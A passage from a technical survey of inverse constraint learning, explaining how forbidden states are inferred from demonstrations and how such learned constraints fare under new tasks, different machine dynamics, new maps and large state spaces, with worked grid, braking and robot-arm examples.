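Learning the reward creates a further ambiguity. In the same experiment, both groups' learned preferences included a dislike of water. If everyone avoids water, a strong enough dislike explains the trajectories almost as well as a ban does. Which explanation is chosen depends on the threshold, and Shah and colleagues call setting it arguably the most critical step. A threshold that is too low marks cells the experts merely disliked as forbidden, while one that is too high misses real walls.

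Of the thresholds tested on a 5-by-5 grid, which ranged from 0.01 to 2, the highest gave the fewest false positives. With a single group, a threshold of 2 means the learner lists a cell as forbidden only if at least 86% of the expected trajectories would pass through it. Few cells on an open map lie on that many trajectories, so a learner with this setting will also miss most of the forbidden cells.

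Shah and colleagues also compared MOCI with two methods that assume a single known goal: the greedy search of McPherson and colleagues and the neural network from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Malik, Anwar and colleagues. The comparison used the mean squared difference between the true and the learned constraint on a 5-by-5 grid.

| Method | Mean squared error | Equivalent in wrong cells out of 25 | Run-time relative to greedy search |
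|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.25 | about 6 | 1 |
| Neural network | 0.36 | 9 | 30 |
| MOCI | 0.027 | fewer than 1 | 2.4 |

Grouping the demonstrators does not seem to be the main reason for this lead. In a separate test, Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with one group and with two on the same mixed demonstrations, 50 times each. The average error was 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. MOCI also found nearly as many of the forbidden cells with one group (93.5%) as with two (95.5%). Without grouping, it was therefore about as accurate as it had been when it beat the other methods.

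A more likely explanation is that MOCI learns the reward. The greedy search must be given a reward, and no single reward fits both kinds of agent. A compromise reward learned from the pooled trajectories may be good enough to find the shared constraints, although it describes neither group well. The comparison does not separate these effects, and small grids with two opposite preferences are an easy case.

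MOCI learns only hard constraints and considers only cells that nobody visited. As in some earlier methods, a single violation anywhere in the data set therefore stops it from marking that cell as forbidden. The user must also choose the number of groups in advance. Choosing too few groups forces demonstrators with different preferences to share one distorted reward, while choosing too many separates demonstrators who have the same preferences.

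### What the relaxations cost

When outcomes are random, the learner needs to know how often each action goes wrong. An 81-cell grid with eight actions has 648 state-action pairs, each with its own probabilities, and an error in those probabilities changes which moves a chance constraint rules out. But McPherson and colleagues give the same order of growth for their method's computation as for the original greedy search, $|S|^2(|S| + |A|)$. On a map with many more cells than actions, doubling the number of cells multiplies the work by about eight for either method.

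Sampling takes more computation because the learner has to score every list it tries. Many constraint-learning methods do this by solving for a new policy each time. Papadimitriou and Brown's method avoids this because its likelihood needs only the rewards of existing demonstrations. On the two running robots, it took just under an hour, while the method of Gaurav and colleagues, which alternates between learning a policy and learning the constraint, took about six. The speedup depends on having people sort the demonstrations, which must include bad ones.

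Learned penalties require no extra labels, but the learner must recalculate the expected traffic after each adjustment, whereas the greedy search recalculates it only after adding an entry to the list. The learner also has to estimate how often people break a rule, which takes more demonstrations the rarer the violations are. A learner needs several hundred walks to distinguish a rule that people break once in a hundred walks from one they never break. At that rate, 100 independent walks would still contain no violation 37% of the time.

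When goals are unknown, MOCI multiplies the work by the number of groups and the number of adjustments to their preferences. Shah and colleagues estimate that run-time grows with the number of cells times the number of actions times the trajectory length. By that estimate, run-time should increase eightfold from a 5-by-5 to a 10-by-10 grid with trajectories twice as long. The measured run-time rose about fivefold for direct paths, from 0.3 to 1.6 seconds, and about twelvefold for wandering ones, from 0.4 to 4.7 seconds. The estimate assumes a constant number of candidate cells, but if the number of demonstrations stays at 20 while the map grows, more cells go unvisited, which leaves more candidates to test and more chances to list a harmless cell. In the same experiments, the false positive rate rose slightly as the grid grew.

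## Does the learned set still hold for a new task, different dynamics or a new map?

A forbidden set is useful mainly to agents other than the demonstrator, and their circumstances rarely match the demonstrator's. A new agent may have a different goal on the same map, be a different machine for which the same action has different effects, or work on a different map with states that no demonstrator ever visited. The set can remain valid under one of these changes but not another.

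### A new goal on the same map

Liu and colleagues compare a forbidden cell with a penalty on a small routing problem. The best route to the goal runs through one cell and earns 10 points, while the best route around that cell earns 9. The expert always goes around. A learner can explain this by forbidding the cell, or by allowing it with a penalty of $1+\eta$ points, for any $\eta > 0$. In a new task, the route through the cell still earns 10 points, but the route around it earns only $9-2\eta$. The table shows the case $\eta = 0.5$.

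| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Old task | 10 | 9 |
| Old task with the penalty | 8.5 | 9 |
| New task | 10 | 8 |
| New task with the penalty | 8.5 | 8 |

In the old task, the agent with the penalty and the agent with the forbidden cell both take the detour. In the new task, the agent with the penalty cuts through the cell because 8.5 is more than 8, while the agent with the forbidden cell still goes around.

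The penalty fails because the demonstrations set only a lower limit on it. The expert lost one point by going around, so any penalty above one point explains the choice. A penalty of 1,000 points would have fitted equally well and would also have worked in the new task. A ban acts like an infinite penalty, which is an assumption the learner adds to the data. Liu and colleagues describe the two explanations as different *inductive biases*, or ways of going beyond the evidence.

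### When the expert only disliked the cell

The ban fails in the opposite case, where the learner has mistaken a preference for a prohibition. Suppose the expert dislikes crossing a muddy cell as much as losing 1.5 points. In a later task, the route through the mud earns 10 points and the only other route earns 3. The expert would walk through the mud, for a net 8.5 points. An agent that obeys the ban takes the other route and ends up 5.5 points worse off. If there is no other route, the agent cannot do the task at all.

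An observer can tell a penalty from a ban only by watching the expert when going around the cell loses more points. If the expert still avoids the cell when the detour loses 20 points, any penalty must exceed 20. No number of such observations can prove a ban, but the designer may not need that proof. If no task on the map offers more than 50 points for crossing the cell, a penalty above 50 and a ban lead to the same behaviour.

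Without such observations, the choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. Treating a prohibition as a dislike can send an agent into a pit, while the opposite mistake usually loses some reward. That is a reason to choose the prohibition for safety, but it is not evidence that the prohibition better explains what the expert did.

### Penalties are easier to learn

Neural constraint learners usually solve three nested problems, finding a cost function, a multiplier that weights those costs against the reward, and the best policy under that weighting. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), prove that the multiplier is unnecessary if the learner can scale the cost function freely, because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling the multiplier. Without the multiplier, the problem becomes ordinary reward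 learning, in which the learner subtracts a learned penalty from the known reward.

Hugessen and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay on one side of a position limit. Their full version earned significantly more reward before the first violation than a standard neural constraint learner, and it had a lower violation rate on three of the four summary statistics. The two methods also used different algorithms to train the policy, so they do not conclude that reward learning is better in every case.

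Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the simpler approach *inverse reward correction* and compare how many samples each approach needs. Their upper bound for constraint learning is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. That is about 11 for $\gamma = 0.7$ and 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The constraint learner needs the extra samples to estimate whether each action the expert never took would have earned more reward than the expert's choice. If so, the learner gives that action a cost, by the same argument that Chou and colleagues apply to whole trajectories.

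### Corrected rewards fail when the stakes change

The extra samples matter once an agent has a new task. Yue and colleagues give an example on a grid of two columns and five rows, with a discount factor of 0.7. The goal is worth 10 points, and a forbidden cell on the direct route carries a learned penalty of 3 points. At the junction, going straight on is worth 1.9 points and taking the detour is worth 2.4. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 points and some moves have become unreliable, but the penalty is still 3 points. Going straight on is now worth 6.8 points and the detour 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward would have been enough to cause this, since the detour would then have been worth 4.8 points, still less than 6.8.

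The experiments used four 7-by-7 grids. In the original environments, the goal was worth 1 point and 5% of moves were random. In the new ones, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 points, and 10% of moves were random. Reward correction learned faster in the original environments, but its penalties led to constraint violations in the new ones. Agents with the learned cost functions stopped violating the constraints and came close to the expert's reward.

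In another test on one of the grids, Yue and colleagues changed only the reward for reaching the goal. The penalty kept the agent safe when the reward rose from 1 to 1.4, but not when it rose to 1.6. The cost function kept the agent safe up to 2, the highest value tested. They also trained a simulated two-legged robot that had to stay out of one end of its track. In the new environment, they raised its rewards by 10% and added a little noise to its observations. These changes made the corrected reward unsafe, while the cost function transferred better.

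Hugessen and colleagues recommend learning the cost as a penalty, then using it as a constraint in the new task with a new multiplier. They argue that this loses nothing, because learning a penalty and learning a constraint produce the same function up to a scale factor. The failures above do not contradict this recommendation, because Yue and colleagues left the old penalty in the reward. Liu and colleagues are less optimistic about converting a penalty into a constraint, because finding the right multiplier may be as hard as learning the constraint directly.

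For a hard constraint, the sign of the learned costs matters more than their scale, which hardly matters because the forbidden set is every pair with a positive cost. A bonus of 1.5 points for a cell on the detour would explain the expert's choice just as well as a penalty on the direct route, but no cut-off would turn that bonus into the correct forbidden set. Hugessen and colleagues avoid this by pushing the learned costs to be positive, so that they can only discourage the agent from going somewhere.

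### What the guarantee for a new task covers

Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint remains effective in a new environment only for state-action pairs that would earn more than the expert's choice in both the old environment and the new one. The extra reward makes it possible to infer the constraint in the old environment, and would give the agent a reason to violate it in the new one.

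Suppose the next agent on the nine-cell map has to go from A3 to C3, and there is a pit at B3 on the direct route. The detour from A1 to C1 put B1 on the list, and that ban is still correct for the new task. But the detour gave no evidence about B3, so the guarantee does not cover the pit.

The guarantee is also limited to hard constraints, because a forbidden set contains no cost estimates that could be wrong. With a soft constraint, an underestimated cost that was harmless in the original environment can lead to a violation when the dynamics change. In another example from Yue and colleagues, the true cost of entering a cell is 1, the learner's estimate is 0.85, and the budget is 0.8 (ignoring discounting). Both figures exceed the budget, so the error has no effect at first. In the new environment, a move towards the cell succeeds only nine times in ten. The true expected cost is then 0.9,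 which is still over budget, but the learner's estimate falls to 0.765, so the agent makes the move.

### Why the learned set depends on the demonstrator's machine

Liu and colleagues say the constraint in their routing example is independent of both the reward and the dynamics. That is true if the forbidden set consists of the failure states themselves, such as the places where the trees stand. But Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint learner recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. This tube depends on the dynamics of the demonstrator's own machine.

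Their proof follows a learner through one round:

1. The learner trains an agent with no constraint. The agent maximises its reward while keeping its behaviour as varied as possible, so it visits every state with some probability.
2. The expert behaves in the same varied way but never fails. It therefore visits every state outside the tube with some probability, and none inside it, because entering the tube makes failure certain.
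3. The learner fits a score that separates the agent's states from the expert's.

If $\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)$ and $\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)$ are the frequencies with which the two visit a state $s$, the best score is

$$\hat{c}(s) = \ln \frac{\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}.$$

The score is infinite inside the tube, where the expert's frequency is zero, and finite everywhere else.

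On the icy road, cell 4 is the only failure state and cell 3 is the ice that leads into it. Suppose 30% of the agent's visits and 10% of the expert's are to cell 2. Cell 2 then scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Cells 3 and 4 both score infinity, so the learner lists the ice as well as the failure state.

The proof assumes that the expert visits every safe state. An expert who took only the best route would go straight from cell 1 to the ring road, and cell 2 would then get an infinite score too, although it is safe. The learner forbids everything the expert never visits, which is also the useless optimum of the likelihood method, and this is correct here only because the expert is assumed to visit every safe state. Qadri and colleagues recognise that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, and note that demonstrations of many tasks come closer to it.

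### The rule for empty states computes the same set

In a deterministic MDP, the recursive rule for empty states also produces the tube. Let $F$ be the set of failure states. The rule begins with $T_0 = F$ and repeats

$$T_{k+1} = T_k \cup \{s : \text{every action in } s \text{ leads into } T_k\}$$

until no more states join. On the icy road, only cell 3 joins cell 4.

Every state in $T_k$ leads to failure within $k$ moves, whatever the agent does. When the rule stops adding states, each state outside the final set has at least one action that leads to another state outside it, so the agent can stay out forever. The final set is therefore exactly the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues define the tube for a machine that also faces the worst possible disturbance, such as wind. To match that definition, the rule would have to add a state if every action *could*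 lead into the set.

The rule needs both the failure states and a model of where each action leads. Someone who knows the failure states can apply it again to a new machine, but demonstrations reveal at best its result for the old one. Qadri and colleagues compare learning this result to learning a value function, which gives the total reward obtainable from each state, instead of the reward itself. The value function makes it easier to choose an action but is harder to transfer.

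### An agile car and a clumsy one

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. Its state is its position and heading. The car moves forward at a speed of 0.6 by default, and a disturbance can push it at up to 0.6 along each axis of the map. The agile version can change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. Both limits are 0.7 for the clumsy version.

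These numbers are why the tubes differ. Suppose a car faces the obstacle along one of the axes while the disturbance pushes it forward at 0.6. The agile car can reverse at 0.9 and get away. The clumsy car can reverse at only 0.1, so it keeps drifting towards the obstacle at 0.5 and will hit it unless it can turn aside in time.

For each car, the learner received about 200 expert demonstrations with different starts and goals, but not the obstacle's location. Qadri and colleagues calculated the true tubes separately, on a grid of 8 million states. The clumsy car had the larger tube, and each car's learned set resembled its true tube. The researchers attribute the errors in the learned sets to parts of the state space that the demonstrations hardly covered.

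The evidence for this resemblance is mostly visual. Qadri and colleagues report accuracy scores over three runs, but according to the caption, these compare the learned sets with the obstacle, not with the tubes. The distinction is easy to miss with the agile car because it can escape from almost anywhere outside the obstacle, so its tube and its failure set nearly coincide. Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier experiments often used agile systems like this one.

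### Passing the list to another machine

A learned set can be wrong when the dynamics change. Suppose a car and a lorry drive towards a wall, and the state is the distance to the wall and the speed. The car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 4 m/s², so at 20 m/s the car needs 25 metres to stop and the lorry needs 50.

| Distance to the wall at 20 m/s | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | can stop | can stop |
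| 40 m | can stop | will crash |
| 20 m | will crash | will crash |

Suppose a lorry uses a list learned from car drivers. At 20 m/s the list forbids only distances below 25 metres, so it permits the lorry to be 40 metres from the wall. From there, the lorry will hit the wall at about 9 m/s even with full braking. A filter that only checks whether the next state is on the list would intervene too late.

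The list is still usable if the lorry's planner looks far enough ahead. The planner can treat the listed states as failures and apply the recursive rule using the lorry's own brakes. At 20 m/s, the rule then shows that every distance below 50 metres leads to a listed state. Qadri and colleagues likewise conclude that a less agile machine can use a constraint learned from a fully agile one without becoming too cautious. Their argument assumes that the new machine optimises its whole route under the constraint.

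The braking example contradicts their expectation that a clumsy machine will become too cautious if it gets its list from a moderately agile one. So does their own assumption that the more agile machine's tube lies inside the clumsy machine's tube. A clumsy machine that starts outside its own tube can stay outside it forever. It then also stays outside the smaller tube, so avoiding that tube requires no extra caution.

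A set learned from a less capable machine can restrict a more capable one unnecessarily. A list learned from lorry drivers forbids a car from doing 20 m/s within 50 metres of the wall, although the car could stop in half that distance. On the icy road, suppose a new machine can jump from cell 3 straight to the goal for one point. With only cell 4 forbidden, it reaches the goal for three points. If its list also contains cell 3, it has to take the ring road for six. In a forest, the clumsy car's tubes around two trees may overlap and close a gap that an agile car could drive through. Qadri and colleagues note that the new machine may then have no permitted route.

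One machine may also brake better but steer worse than another. Neither machine's tube then contains the other's, so a list learned from one is too strict for the other in some states and too lax in others.

### Getting from the tube back to the failure states

As a possible remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, learning a set from each, and keeping only the states that all the sets contain. For the car and the lorry at 20 m/s, this leaves the distances below 25 metres, which is the set learned from the car. When the tubes are nested, the intersection is the tube of the most agile demonstrator. It approaches the true failure set only if that demonstrator can avoid failure from almost every state outside the failure set.

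For an agent with the same dynamics as the demonstrator, the tube is an advantage, because learning it from demonstrations removes the need to compute it with the recursive rule. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the tube to build a safety filter that changes a controller's commands as little as possible. A learned constraint labels simulated states as safe or unsafe, and a second network learns the filter from these labels. In four simulated environments, the filter outperformed earlier methods and performed nearly as well as one trained on the true labels. Yang and Sibai warn that if the expert departs from the assumed controller for reasons other than safety, the learned set will also include safe states that the controller would have visited but the expert did not.

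Yue and colleagues bound how much reward an agent can lose by using a learned cost function after the dynamics change. The bound assumes that the true constraint stays the same and that the agent visits every safe state with at least some minimum probability. It depends on how far apart the two sets of dynamics are, on the error in the learned cost, and on how well that cost works with the new reward under the old dynamics. The bound is too loose for practical estimates because one of its factors, $|S||A|^{2+1/(1-\gamma)}$, is about 3.2 million for a 7-by-7 grid with eight actions and a discount factor of 0.7.

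### A new map has states the list has never named

A list of named cells fails on a new map for a simpler reason, because its entries, such as "B1", refer to places on the old map. If the new map uses the same labels, its B1 is an unrelated place, so the list forbids it for no reason and fails to forbid the real dangers. If the new map uses different labels, the list forbids nothing. More demonstrations on the old map would not help, because they could only add or remove old cells. The experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Qadri and colleagues do not test this case, because they keep the obstacles in the same places.

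To carry a constraint to a new map, the learner needs a description that applies to both maps, such as the feature constraints of Scobee and Sastry. If the learner forbids mud instead of B1, an agent can apply the ban wherever it can recognise mud. The designer has to supply the features, and the demonstrations have to show which one mattered. If B1 is muddy, steep and shaded, and the expert walks around it, any of the three could be the reason. Expert demonstrations of other tasks can help to identify which.

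| Task | What the expert does | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks around B1 | mud, slope, shade |
| 2 | crosses a shaded cell | mud, slope |
| 3 | crosses a muddy cell | slope |

An agent on a new map can now avoid steep cells, though this constraint may still be too broad. If only muddy slopes are dangerous, the agent will also avoid dry ones. If none of the features captures the real reason, the learner infers the wrong constraint. In the example with the lion and the two bridges, a learner with a feature for "low bridge" and none for "lion" would ban low bridges everywhere.

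Another option is to measure similarity between states and have the agent treat a new state as forbidden if it is close enough to a listed one. The designer then doesn't have to name the dangerous property, but still has to decide which differences matter and set the threshold. For example, a bridge with a lion behind a pillar looks almost the same in photographs as a bridge without one, so comparing the images could miss the danger.

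A well-chosen feature can also help a constraint transfer to a different machine. Qadri and colleagues observe that arguments for transferring learned rewards often assume features that do not depend on the dynamics, and suggest learning constraints on such features too. In the braking example, the designer could use the machine's stopping distance minus its distance from the wall. Forbidding positive values of this feature gives the right limit for both the car and the lorry, at any wall. The designer would have to know that braking mattered, and each machine would need a value for its own stopping distance.

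### Demonstrations from several tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), start from the observation that some constraints apply whatever the task. A kitchen robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their method learns one constraint from experts who perform different tasks, each with a known reward. It alternates between two steps:

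1. For each task, train an agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. Choose the constraint that penalises these agents most heavily compared with the experts, averaged over all tasks.

For $K$ tasks, the second step maximises

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^E, c) \right],$$

where $J(\pi, c)$ is the total cost of a policy $\pi$ under the constraint $c$, $\pi_k$ is the trained agent for task $k$, and $\pi_k^E$ is the expert. In full, the method also averages over the agents from earlier rounds. A state gets a high cost if agents keep exploiting it and no expert goes there. A state that an expert uses in any of the tasks is expensive to forbid.

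On the nine-cell map, the detour from A1 to C1 left A3, B3 and C3 undecided, but one demonstration of a second task, going from A3 to C3, can settle all three. If the expert walks straight across, all three cells are clear, and the only remaining candidate for the forbidden set is B1 alone. If the expert goes down to row 2 and back up, A3 and C3 are clear and B3 must be forbidden, because the direct route would have been shorter. Repeating the detour from A1 to C1 would not settle any of these cells, however many times the expert walked it.

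The choice of tasks therefore matters more than the number of demonstrations. Tasks that start and end in different places show that more of the map is allowed, and tasks in which a detour loses a lot of reward give better evidence that the expert considers a cell forbidden. Every round trains an agent for every task, so adding tasks requires more computation. Qadri and colleagues, who used this method for their two cars, stopped at about 200 tasks for this reason.

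Pooling demonstrations from several tasks is safe only if the same constraint applies in all of them. An ambulance driver may use a bus lane that is closed to a delivery driver. If a learner combines their demonstrations, the ambulance driver's trips count as evidence against forbidding the bus lane, and a method that tolerates no violations in the demonstrations will treat the lane as allowed for everyone. A feature indicating whether the driver is on an emergency call would prevent this, but the designer has to anticipate the need for it.

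## What happens when there are too many states to list?

Robot arms often have seven joints. If a designer divides the range of each joint into 20 positions, the arm has $20^7$ states, or 1.28 billion. Including 20 speeds for each joint raises the number to about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$. Each number needed to describe a state is a *dimension*, and every added dimension here multiplies the number of states by 20. Researchers call this growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

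### Memory, computation and data

The greedy search stores one probability for each pair of a state and a minimal constraint. Forbidding any single state is a minimal constraint, so memory use grows with the square of the number of states. A 9-by-9 grid with 92 minimal constraints requires 7,452 probabilities. The arm would require about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$, which would fill 13 million terabytes. Restricting the learner to 100 candidate regions supplied by the designer would reduce this to about one terabyte, even with the arm's speeds left out of the state.

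The integer program has one variable per cell, and the learner runs it once for each cell it tries to prove forbidden. At a thousandth of a second per run, testing the whole arm would take 15 days, and no solver handles a billion variables that quickly. The learner can skip every cell that no sampled lower-cost trajectory crosses, because it could never prove such a cell forbidden. But 10,000 sampled trajectories of 100 steps each cross at most a million cells, less than 0.1% of the arm's cells, so almost all cells would stay undecided.

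There would also be too few demonstrations, because each one clears only the cells it visits. A demonstration of 1,000 steps clears at most 1,000 cells, so clearing half of the arm's states would take at least 640,000 such demonstrations, even if no two visited the same cell.

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove how many samples are enough when the learner also has to find out where each action leads. With high probability, their learner reaches an error of at most $\varepsilon$ after

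$$n \le \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\check\sigma^2\,|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

samples. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\check\sigma$ depends mainly on the sizes of the rewards and costs, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The error concerns the whole set of cost functions that would explain the expert. Every cost function that truly explains the expert must have a close match among the learned ones, and every learned one must have a close match among the true ones.

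The bound is proportional to the number of state-action pairs, which grows exponentially with the number of joints. For an arm with seven joints, going from 20 to 40 positions per joint multiplies both the number of states and the bound by $2^7 = 128$. The learner counts its visits to each pair separately, and its uncertainty about a pair shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that count, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

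A finer grid can also make $\check\sigma$ larger. A single wrong step usually makes less difference on a finer grid, so the smallest difference in value between the expert's choice and an alternative tends to shrink, and $\check\sigma$ grows as that difference shrinks.

The learner collects the samples in this bound by moving through the environment and observing, in each state it visits, which action the expert would take. Recorded demonstrations differ because they don't show what the expert would do in states it avoided. The bound is also only an upper limit. Yue and colleagues leave a lower limit to future work, so they have not shown that every method needs this many samples.

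The number of cells depends partly on what the designer divides. Chou and colleagues separate the robot's state from the properties that the constraint concerns. If the constraint limits only the position and tilt of the arm's hand, six numbers are enough, and dividing each into 20 gives 64 million cells. If it limits only the hand's position, there are 8,000. The designer has to know which properties matter to reduce the number of cells this way.

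### Coarser cells

The simplest remedy is to use fewer, larger cells. Stocking and colleagues did this with their simulated pendulum, which the agent controls with a motor. They divided the two dimensions of its state, angle and angular speed, into ten intervals each, which gives 100 cells that are 36 degrees wide and 1.2 radians per second high.

A greedy search also needs a table of where each action leads. To fill it in, the learner starts the pendulum at the centre of a cell, applies a constant torque for a fixed time, and records the cell where the pendulum ends up. It also records every candidate forbidden region that the pendulum passes through on the way. Otherwise, the agent could cross a forbidden region undetected between two recorded moments.

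The time step has to suit the size of the cells. Suppose the pendulum starts at the centre of one of the slower cells, moving at 0.6 radians per second. To reach the next cell, it has to change its speed by 0.6 or travel 18 degrees. In a tenth of a second, even the strongest torque changes its speed by at most about 0.3, and it travels only about four degrees. It ends in the same cell, and the next step begins again from that cell's centre, so in the table the pendulum can never leave. Stocking and colleagues found that this is why constraint inference on their coarsest grid did poorly with a short time step.

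They then compared grids of 100, 400, 900 and 1,600 cells. They tested each grid on two possible true constraints, with 65 simulated demonstrations for each, and the learner always ranked the same 100 candidate regions. Finer grids reproduced the pendulum's motion more accurately, although the benefit shrank above 900 cells. Finer grids improved the ranking much less. With a suitable time step, the learner placed the true region among the five most likely after nine demonstrations on every grid. Going from 100 to 400 cells mainly made the result less sensitive to the time step.

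A rough model was therefore good enough to tell which region the demonstrators avoided, but not to control a pendulum safely. Stocking and colleagues warn that a trajectory the table allows may be unsafe or impossible in reality. The table records only what happens from the centre of each cell, so a pendulum that starts near the edge of a cell may swing into a forbidden region even when the table shows that it won't.

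Stocking and colleagues took their larger example from medicine. People with lower back pain may avoid certain postures when they stand up from a chair, and a list of those postures could help a doctor find the cause. They modelled the movement as a leaning pole that can change its length. The state's four dimensions are the pole's angle, its length and the speed at which each changes. They divided angle and length into ten intervals each and the two speeds into five each, which gives 2,500 states. From five simulated demonstrations, the learner's two most likely regions closely matched the true constraint, although the true constraint's edges did not line up with those of the candidate regions. The computation took about five minutes on one processor core.

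The forbidden set stays explicit here, and each entry is a combination of lean and length that a doctor could look up. But with many dimensions, there are still too many states to list. Even with only five intervals per dimension, the positions and speeds of a seven-joint arm give $5^{14}$ states, about 6.1 billion.

### Counting sampled runs

The greedy search needs a table of states only to calculate how many unconstrained demonstrators would enter each candidate region. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, estimate that share by simulation instead:

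1. Train a neural network to behave like demonstrators who pursue the known goal with nothing forbidden.
2. Let it perform the task many times and record the share of runs that enter each candidate region.
3. Rank the candidates by these shares and choose as the greedy search does.

The accuracy of the second step depends on the number of runs, not the number of states. With $n$ independent runs, the probability that the estimated share for one region is wrong by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\epsilon^2 n}$. After 10,000 runs, the chance of an error above two percentage points is less than one in 1,000, regardless of how many dimensions the system has.

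This limit covers only the error from random sampling. If the network has learned the wrong behaviour, more runs will not correct it. For instance, networks for continuous control usually draw actions from a single bell curve, so they commit to one strategy, such as passing an obstacle on the left, even where some demonstrators would pass on the left and others on the right. Stocking and colleagues avoid this by letting the network choose from a short list of actions, each with its own probability.

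Very competent demonstrators pose another difficulty because without constraints they would nearly all take the same route. Suppose the walkers to the station care three times as much about route length as in the original example. Only about two of every 1,000 simulated walkers then take the hill, too few to estimate its share reliably. Stocking and colleagues propose simulating less careful walkers and correcting for the difference. Here the learner can simulate the walkers from the original example, about 90 of every 1,000 of whom take the hill. It then multiplies the weight of each walk by $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the walk's reward in the original example. This makes longer routes count for less and recovers the correct share of 0.2%, using about 90 hill walks instead of two.

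When the true region lay near the pendulum's stable resting position, the sampling method ranked it as high as the best coarse grid did. Sampling did better when the region lay where the pendulum is unstable. Small errors grow quickly there, so rounding the state to the centre of a cell leads to larger errors.

They also tested the method on a physical one-tenth-scale car that a person drove around an obstacle by remote control. Dividing each of the car's four state dimensions into 20 intervals would have given 160,000 cells. The learner instead sampled 1,000 simulated drives and ranked 28 candidate regions, 14 in each lane, before it saw any demonstration. It then chose a region for each of seven demonstrations, one at a time. In three cases it chose the region that best matched the obstacle, and in the other four it chose the region next to it, because the driver had turned slightly earlier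 than necessary. Each choice took almost no time, since the learner only had to rule out the candidates that the car had entered.

The result is easy to read because the designer wrote the possible constraints in advance. Stocking and colleagues acknowledge that the learner can therefore find only constraints on that list. Sampling removes the grid over the states, but a grid of candidate constraints over all seven joints of an arm would again have 1.28 billion cells, most of which would hardly ever appear in 10,000 runs.

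### A box takes two numbers per dimension

A designer who cannot name the candidate regions may still know the shape of the forbidden set. Suppose it is one unbroken stretch somewhere on a strip of 20 cells. Demonstrators have visited cells 3 and 15, and comparing their demonstrations with lower-cost trajectories has proved that cells 8 and 11 are forbidden.

| Cells | Without a known shape | If the set is one stretch |
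|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | undecided | safe |
| 3 | safe | safe |
| 4–7 | undecided | undecided |
| 8 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 9–10 | undecided | forbidden |
| 11 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 12–14 | undecided | undecided |
| 15 | safe | safe |
| 16–20 | undecided | safe |

A stretch that contains cells 8 and 11 must also contain 9 and 10. It cannot contain cell 2, because it would then also contain cell 3, where a demonstrator stood. Four observations are therefore enough to tell whether each of 13 cells is safe, instead of four. Nine of the 13 are known to be safe, and most of those were never visited.

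The same reasoning works in more dimensions with a box, which is defined by a lower and an upper limit in each dimension. Chou and colleagues replace the integer program's variables for single cells with these limits. The program then searches for a box that contains no demonstrated point and at least one point of every lower-cost trajectory. For a six-dimensional constraint on the pose of a hand, the unknown set is described by 12 numbers instead of 64 million cells.

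The learner tests a state the same way it tested cells on the grid, but it can now also prove that a state is safe if no box that fits the data contains it. If some of these boxes contain the state and others do not, the learner returns "unsure".

The learner cannot test every point of a continuous space, but if it describes the forbidden region as a box, it only needs to find the box's edges. It starts from one point that is proved forbidden and searches outwards in both directions along each dimension for where the proof stops holding, halving the remaining range with each test. Ten tests narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width, so six dimensions with two directions each take 120 tests.

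Chou and colleagues tried this on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to keep the position and tilt of its hand within 12 limits, as when carrying a full cup. Seven computed demonstrations were enough to recover the limits almost exactly, and every state that the method marked as provably safe or provably forbidden was marked correctly. When a person gave five demonstrations in virtual reality, the method forbade too much of one angle's range until the fifth demonstration passed through the wrongly forbidden part. For a flying robot with 12 state dimensions, two demonstrations were enough to recover the limits on how fast it may rotate.

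A neural network trained on the same data was less accurate than the box method on the arm and did worse still on the flying robot, whose restricted motion provided few lower-cost trajectories to learn from. The box method had a large advantage in these tests because it was given the correct shape.

When the shape is unknown, the learner can start with one box and add another whenever no arrangement fits the data. A U-shaped obstacle needs three boxes. After the second demonstration, two boxes still fitted the data, but they covered some open ground, so the method wrongly declared safe states forbidden. The error disappeared when two boxes could no longer fit later data and the learner added a third. Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantee is lost with too few boxes, although each box still overlaps the true forbidden set somewhere. The guarantee holds with more boxes than necessary,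 but the learner can prove less because more arrangements fit the data. The data can't show how many boxes are enough, because the demonstrations may not have passed near every part of the obstacle.

A diagonal bar is harder because no finite number of upright boxes fits it exactly. After four demonstrations, the learner approximated it closely with six boxes. The network was about as accurate here because it did not have to approximate the slanted edges with boxes.

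The box method is also limited in how much data it can handle. The problem no longer grows with the number of states, but the number of whole-number variables in the program grows in proportion to the number of trajectories. Chou and colleagues name this as the method's main shortcoming.

### Choosing what to observe next

Chou and colleagues picked demonstrations that would be informative about the constraint. They could also learn the U-shaped obstacle from random demonstrations, but they needed more of them. In *active* learning, the learner picks the demonstrations itself.

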